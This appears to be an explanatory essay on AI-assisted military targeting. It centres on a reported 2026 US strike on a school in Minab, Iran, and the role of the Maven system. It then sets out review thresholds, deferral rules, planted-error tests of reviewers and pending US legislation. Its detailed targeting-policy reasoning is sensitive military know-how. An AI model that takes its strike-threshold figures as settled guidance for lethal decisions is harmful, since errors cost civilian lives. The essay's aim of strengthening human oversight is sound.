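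The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, when teachers had begun calling parents to collect their children after bombs fell on Tehran. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, puts the death toll between 157 and 168. It has identified 157 of the dead, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger.

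Central Command began its investigation in March but has not published it. In October, Pentagon officials intended to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States was responsible.

*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the fullest account of the investigation, from unnamed officials who took part in it. They said two Tomahawk missiles had hit the school and its grounds. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base, and the target file still listed it as part of the base. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer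 pitch and play markings.

One American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. A former official told the Associated Press that the Pentagon's lists of sites that forces must not attack were also out of date, and that staff cuts had stopped updates to them. Central Command's civilian-protection team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the officials couldn't say whether one would have exposed the mistake.

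### What AI contributed at Minab

The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the site went into Maven with its old military label and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes. Some staff relied on it too heavily, the officials said, and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials didn't know why. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

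| Claim about AI's part | What supports it |
|---|---|
| US forces used AI tools in the campaign | Central Command says so |
| The school passed through Maven with an outdated label | Unnamed officials from the investigation |
| Staff expected Maven to warn them about old data | The same officials |
| An AI model, and not a person, selected or ranked the school | No public evidence either way |
| Someone looked at a recent image before the strike | Unknown |
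| A slower review would have found the mistake | Unknown |

Press reports from the first week of the war said that Maven, working with Anthropic's Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them. The reports don't show that either program chose the school. In March, according to Futurism, investigators were still asking whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, and later accounts from officials don't say whether any particular model was.

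In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), other unnamed sources said the failure was human. Military Times summarises their explanation as outdated data that people had curated and fed into Maven. This fits what the investigators said six months later. People left a wrong entry in the database, and others may have assumed that the software would catch it.

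Under that assumption, the absence of a flag would seem reassuring. Suppose 2 per cent of the entries on a target list are out of date. If the software flags nine in ten of those and no others, only about 0.2 per cent of the unflagged entries are out of date. If it can't detect old data, the figure is still 2 per cent, and an unflagged entry looks the same on the screen in either case. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures.

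A United Nations fact-finding mission gives a different account of the intelligence. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission concluded the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. The mission called the attack reckless and found no evidence of military use of the school. Both accounts could be true. The old label may have made the building look military, and the report of a commander may have made it seem worth hitting that day. But if that report was decisive, Maven may have mattered less than the officials suggest.

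### How much time did the staff have?

An article in War on the Rocks argues that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target, because staff prepare many targets before a war begins and work in parallel. Fifty teams splitting the 1,000 strikes would have 72 minutes for each target. The "several minutes" in the officials' account isn't a review time either, because it refers to preparing lists.

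The time pressure also had a different source than in the earlier cases. The Patriot crew had a minute because they believed a missile was about to hit them. The school was a fixed building that had been visible in satellite images for years. The officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. The next section covers what a command can do about time pressure it creates itself.

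### Stale data gets past careful people too

Suppose five people review a target in turn, and each catches 80 per cent of the mistakes that can be found in its file. If they work independently, about one such mistake in 3,000 gets past all five. But if a mistake can't be found in the file, all five will miss it, however careful they are, unless one of them checks something outside the file, such as a new picture of the building.

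This can happen without AI. In May 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had wrongly identified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases they used to check the target did not have the embassy's current location, although it had moved there about three years earlier. An intelligence officer had doubts about the building and tried to raise them, but no one stopped the strike.

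Maven might have made such a mistake more likely at Minab by removing hours when someone could have noticed it. But the planners in 1999 had more time for each target and still bombed the embassy. Public information isn't enough to tell whether the school would have survived a slower process that used the same database.

Old entries become more dangerous as the number of targets grows. If one military site in 500 becomes civilian each year, about 18 in a list of 1,000 will have changed after nine years. Those 18 would still be on the list even if a system read every entry correctly and ranked the targets perfectly.

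### Expectations and error rates

Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both interpreted their instruments according to what they expected an attack to look like. As a result, Petrov doubted a false warning, and the crew misread the track of a climbing aircraft as a dive. A commander who cites Petrov as a reason to trust experience over the machine would have to explain why the Vincennes crew should not have trusted theirs. One difference is that Petrov could not check the warning in the time he had, whereas someone on the Vincennes could have read the aircraft's altitude off the screen twice to see whether it was climbing.

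The cases also can't show whether commanders should override their systems more often or less, because hardly anyone writes about the occasions when a system was right, the crew followed it and nothing went wrong. Suppose crews follow a system 10,000 times, with 20 disasters, and override it 100 times, with 5 disasters. A historian who collected only disasters would find four times as many from following the system as from overriding it. Yet overriding it would be 25 times as likely to end in disaster (5 per cent against 0.2 per cent).

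Even the strike on Minab does not establish an error rate, although the number of targets that day is public. One mistaken strike among 1,000 would be an error rate of 0.1 per cent only if there were no other mistakes. The UN mission also attributed to the United States a strike that day on a sports centre in Lamerd, though Central Command says it launched no strikes into the city. Other mistakes might never be noticed, because a strike on an empty civilian warehouse is less likely to attract investigators than one on a school where more than a hundred children died.

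## How can a command turn a threshold into a working rule?

A duty officer given a threshold of 95 per cent still needs to know what evidence to ask for, who may approve the strike and how long to spend on the decision. According to an article in The Cove, published Australian doctrine doesn't yet state what standard a commander must meet when AI has recommended a strike and the whole decision takes under 90 seconds. A command can handle part of the problem in software that withholds doubtful recommendations, and the rest in written orders.

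### Withholding doubtful calls

A system with a reject option gives no label when its confidence falls below a set level, and a person decides instead. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out where to set that level. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label, d for a withheld one and zero for a right one, the system should give a label only when the probability that its best label is right is at least 1 − d. If d is 0.1, that probability must be at least 90 per cent.

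This version of Chow's rule gives all wrong labels equal weight. When a wrong strike is worse than a missed launcher, each label needs its own cut-off, and these are the same limits that determine whether a check is worth making. For the vehicle among the houses, the system would answer "hostile" when the probability of hostility is above about 98.9 per cent and "harmless" when it is below 20 per cent. It would pass any case in between to an officer.

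The rule depends on scores that are accurate near the cut-offs. The unit that checked 200 recommendations could have its system withhold every call scored below 95 per cent. That would remove 35 wrong calls and 65 right ones, leaving 100 calls, of which 88 are right. Since 95 per cent is the system's highest score, no cut-off can raise its precision to 95 per cent. A reject option also would not catch a drilling rig that the system confidently labels a launcher. The withheld cases are often hard for people too, so a command should measure its analysts' accuracy on those cases rather than on an ordinary mixture.

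Learned deferral also takes into account whether a person would do better than the model. Engineers collect cases with known answers that both the model and the analysts have judged. They train a system on these cases to estimate, for each new case, whether the model or the analysts are more likely to be right.

In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles with the same score, the system was right about 99 per cent of the 800 in open country but only 79 per cent of the 200 in cities. A reject option can't separate these groups, because the scores are equal. If an analyst is right 90 per cent of the time in both settings, deferral would send only the city vehicles to the analyst. There would be 28 errors (8 by the system and 20 by the analyst), compared with 50 for the system alone and 100 for the analyst alone.

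Engineers would need about 170 confirmed city vehicles each for the analyst and the AI to have a good chance of detecting that the analyst does better in cities. By then the analyst may have moved to another post. An analyst who was right 90 per cent of the time on ten vehicles a shift may also do much worse on 200. Once analysts stop seeing open-country vehicles, nobody knows how well they would judge such vehicles, so the command should keep sending a few cases to both the analysts and the AI. The engineers must also weight errors by the harm they do, or the system will treat a wrong strike and a missed launcher as equally bad.

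Congress is considering such a requirement. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares several Senate bills, including one from Kirsten Gillibrand that would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for additional review. A confident mistake would get that review only if it looked anomalous.

### One policy worked through

CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a decision-support system, and prepare to change the system's settings as conditions and their own tolerance of risk change. The table gives an example for an imaginary brigade. Its values are invented, and a real command would have to work out its own from the harms it expects.

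| Decision | Least probability of being right | Independent evidence | Who may approve | Least review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a drone to look | 10% | None | Duty operator | None |
| Intercept a missile where no crewed aircraft can be | 10% | Confirmation that the airspace is clear | Battery crew, under standing orders | None |
| Strike a vehicle in open country | 90% | One other sensor | Battalion commander | 10 minutes |
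| Strike a vehicle among houses | 95%, or 98.9% if a drone can still check | Another type of sensor and a new image | Brigade commander | 30 minutes |
| Strike a building | 99% | An image from the past day and a search outside the target file | A general | 2 hours |

The requirements rise with the harm an error would do and with the difficulty of undoing the error. A missile strike on a house must therefore meet stricter requirements than sending a drone to a junction, because an operator can recall the drone if the junction is the wrong one. Strikes must also meet the legal requirements, whatever the probability.

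The probabilities in the table come from the unit's record, not from the confidence stated on the screen. Calls with a stated confidence of 95 per cent were right 88 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 7.3 to 1. Firing on a vehicle among houses requires odds of 19 to 1, or 95 per cent, so the other evidence must multiply the odds by at least 2.6. A second detector of the quality described earlier multiplies them by 18 if its errors are independent, which raises the probability to about 99 per cent. If it repeats half of the first detector's false calls, it multiplies them by only 1.8, which raises the probability to 93 per cent, and the officer may not fire.

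Orders also have to cover urgent cases. If a launcher is about to fire on a town, failing to strike it may become ten times as bad, which lowers the threshold among the houses from 95 to 66 per cent (19/29). The brigade could let the officer on the spot shorten the review then, provided the officer records the reason. If the command never reads those reasons, officers will probably start treating every case as urgent.

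### Fifty nominations a day

Suppose the brigade's software nominates 50 targets a day and 95 per cent of them are right. An average day's list then contains 2.5 wrong nominations. Reviewing all 50 at 30 minutes each takes 25 hours. If one person can do this work carefully for five hours a day, the brigade needs five reviewers. If they catch 80 per cent of the wrong nominations, one still gets through every two days on average.

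A list should be free of mistakes only about one day in 13 (0.95⁵⁰ is 0.077). Reviewers who approve everything for a week are therefore almost certainly missing errors, unless the software has become much more accurate.

The brigade can also allow more time for items with higher stakes. If the list has 30 vehicles in open country, 15 among houses and 5 buildings, the minimum times in the table add up to 22.5 hours. That is slightly less than the 25 hours needed to spend 30 minutes on every item, even though each building gets two hours.

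If the list doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, they have half as much time for each nomination. The brigade should therefore limit the list to what its reviewers can handle. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, the rate Whitworth gave for Maven, 500 people would have to be reviewing at all times to give each recommendation 30 minutes of reviewer time.

The pace of actual strikes is less daunting. Just Security cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to Maven workflows in the Iran war, which helped send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Reviewing each target for half an hour would take 1,000 hours, which 50 people could cover in those four days by working five hours a day each. An organisation with 100,000 Maven users could probably have trained 50 reviewers before the war.

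### Keeping the reviewers' judgment independent

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, proposes that the person who finds a target should not also authorise the strike. He accepts that small units may lack the people for this and suggests a short break or a second check instead. He also wants the software to hide its confidence figure until the analyst has recorded a judgment. Before a strike, the decision-maker would state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now.

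An analyst who can't see the figure still knows that the software has called the vehicle hostile. A stricter rule would hide the label too and mix in vehicles that the software has cleared. The experiments in which people answered first suggest that analysts would then catch more of the software's wrong calls but also reject some of its right ones. The rule would also measure how accurate analysts are without help, which learned deferral requires.

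Small details of screen design also matter. Talbert points out that if an analyst needs one click to approve a target and five to question it, approval becomes the default. Written reasons can also become a formality. If "meets criteria, confirmed by system" appears under forty strikes in a row, it is no longer evidence that anyone has thought about them.

### Planted errors and training on failures

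A command can measure its reviewers' vigilance by planting target nominations it knows are wrong. Airport software does something similar when it inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices. If the brigade plants two errors a day and its reviewers catch 48 of the 60 planted in a month, their true catch rate is probably between 70 and 90 per cent. The planted errors add an hour of review a day. The software must block any attempt to strike a planted target.

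The planted errors should resemble the mistakes that do the most harm. A bus labelled as a launcher tests whether reviewers look at the picture. To test whether they check other sources, the brigade could include a file on a former barracks that is now a school, with nothing in the file to reveal the change. It should also plant some confirmed military targets, because reviewers could otherwise catch every error by rejecting everything.

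Reviewers also need to know how the system tends to fail. A course could show them real cases where it mistook drilling rigs for launchers or missed a launcher under a tarpaulin. People often abandon a good algorithm after watching it make mistakes, so the course should also show its successes, in realistic proportions. CSET would require operators involved in lethal operations to pass examinations before they qualify. Just Security finds that most of the Senate bills require training but don't describe what effective training would include. One of the bills, from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to assess whether people keep their own skills as they use more AI.

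### Logging, and withdrawing permission

For every nomination, the log should record the score, the software version, the reviewer's first judgment, the final decision, the reason for it and, where possible, what the target turned out to be. An analyst can then count how often officers followed right advice, followed wrong advice, rejected right advice and rejected wrong advice. A log of strikes alone would omit the sound nominations that officers rejected. CSET recommends that each unit have a responsible-AI officer who documents system flaws and users' mistakes and reports them to superiors, much as safety officers already report accidents.

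Permission to use a system should lapse when the conditions it was based on no longer hold. According to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time in early tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are old, but a unit with similar test results could forbid using the system to identify tanks in snow.

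Less visible changes need a statistical trigger. The brigade could suspend the system whenever seven or more of 50 randomly chosen and confirmed outcomes are errors. If precision is still 95 per cent, that would happen only about 1 per cent of the time. The rule would catch a fall to 80 per cent about nine times in ten. But a unit that confirms ten outcomes a week would need five weeks to collect 50, so other changes should prompt a suspension without waiting for outcomes, such as a new software version, the first sighting of enemy decoys or a sudden doubling in the share of vehicles flagged.

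CSET wants units to renew their certification regularly and share performance figures with data scientists and testers. The orders should also state how a system regains permission. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight but expects that restrictions will be hard to loosen promptly as the technology improves. A fixed test for lifting a suspension would partly address his concern.

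### Targets that never reach the commander

These safeguards apply to recommendations that somebody sees. Talbert thinks the more serious failure happens earlier, when the software selects what to show. He calls this the triage trap. It differs from automation bias because the alternatives never appear, so the commander can only approve or reject the one target shown.

He describes an exercise in which his team played the enemy and used AI to watch hotel cameras for a member of the opposing team. The person lowered their head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit, and the software moved that camera's footage down the list. When data from another sensor later suggested that the person had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk.

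Talbert proposes that doctrine state when software must display rival explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. A command could also check some of the vehicles the software rejects. If the software examines 10,000 vehicles a day, nominates 50 and misses 20 hostile ones, checking ten rejected vehicles at random each day would find a missed one about every 50 days. Checking vehicles just below the cut-off might find more. Neither method would reliably catch a well-disguised vehicle, which can score very low. The hotel case suggests keeping some sensors and analysts whose leads don't pass through the same ranking.

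### Approval without judgment

The policy also assumes that the officer who approves a strike makes a real decision. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. Just Security notes that the Senate bills don't specify how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. Talbert considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

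Planting errors among the recommendations is a partial answer, because it lets a command measure how well reviewers tell bad targets from sound ones. If they reject 10 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the sound targets, they aren't telling them apart. The command would then have to give them more time or better evidence, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

Even a correct warning may not be enough. Just Security mentions reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab, though the Pentagon has not published its findings. If the reporting is right, the remedy is a rule that a warning about old data blocks the strike until a named person has checked the site, since officers could ignore another on-screen message too.

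Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and sometimes makes things worse. For example, when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot remains responsible and watches closely but keeps both hands off the control stick, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn would rely on testing, training and organisational rules to make the use of AI safe.

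The comparison works well for interceptors, which also have to respond faster than people can. It is weaker for the vehicle among the houses, because engineers know how an aircraft should leave a deck and can test the launch many times, while an enemy is trying to make the targeting system fail.

### More targets, each one lawful

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany raise an objection that would remain even if every target were correct. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and strike so many targets. Software that supplies more targets removes that last limit and can bring armies closer to causing as much destruction as the law allows.

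As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares people who produce 100 targets a year with software that produces 50 a day. If one civilian dies for every two targets hit, striking the 100 targets kills 50 civilians a year, while striking 50 targets a day kills about 9,100. A threshold can't prevent this increase, because it applies to each decision separately.

A command could cap the civilian deaths it expects to cause in each day or week, as well as in each strike. It could also lower M as the most valuable targets disappear. If missing the fiftieth vehicle does only a quarter of the harm of missing the first, and W is still 19, the threshold rises from 95 to 98.7 per cent.

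Shereshevsky discusses changing the law so that strikes based on decision-support systems would be presumed illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or lawful only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that states would have to agree on what "high-value" means, and that defenders might place more of their forces among civilians to exploit the limit. He also leaves open whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. A commander could add that striking faster may shorten a war. The volume of targets still matters, but for these reasons counting strikes won't show how much harm the software caused.

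### When review costs lives

Slow review can also kill people, including civilians under missile attack. Talbert accepts that some safeguards must give way when seconds matter, as in defence against missiles or drone swarms. The table therefore requires no review time for an interceptor.

A command can compare the harms for the 50 nominations. If a 30-minute wait lets 5 per cent of the hostile vehicles escape, about 2.4 get away each day. If the reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, they prevent two wrong strikes. With W at 19, the review does more good than harm unless M is above 16. This calculation ignores any sound nominations that the reviewers reject. M will be far below 16 for a truck carrying fuel, but it might reach that figure for a launcher preparing to fire on a town.

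The delay can often come before the fighting. Staff can examine bridges, barracks and other fixed sites long before a war, then use the remaining minutes to check for recent changes.

### US policy and oversight in 2026

The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The act also requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track AI performance, including efficacy and safety. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, warns that this could become a box-ticking exercise unless agencies turn words like "efficacy" and "safety" into concrete specifications.

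A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September resembles the brigade's policy more closely, though it concerns software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and record which models and versions they used. A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect safety or security.

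Oversight has been thin. On 14 October the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, reported on the Pentagon office for responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April. The department's responsible AI working council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

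The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this may improve. Without monitoring, though, a commander can't know when to suspend a system.

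Congress may impose stricter rules. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to software that recommends targets or plans. An analyst quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine calls that a big change. It would close the gap that leaves a separate intelligence program outside the directive. Senator Adam Schiff's bill also covers software that prioritises or recommends targets, but only if it is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system (Schiff's office, *HALO Act Text*, 2026), so the same gap could remain.

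The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection and would set up a repository for failures and near misses. The House committee also wants an incident-reporting system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check performance against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

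Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill comes closest to setting a numerical standard. It would require evidence that AI systems used in applying force make errors no more often than trained operators. That is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't limit the total number of errors. Just Security reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, ten times what they could have processed before Maven. At an error rate of 5 per cent, going from 100 targets to 1,000 would raise the number of mistakes from 5 to 50.

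The Pentagon objected to AI restrictions in the House defence spending bill partly because they could discourage companies from working with the military, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Congressional Restrictions Would Limit AI Development, Pentagon Claims* (2026).

None of the proposals for 2027 had become law by 17 November. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not taken up its own version. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Greenberg Traurig notes that both bills will expire if Congress doesn't enact a final version before 3 January 2027.
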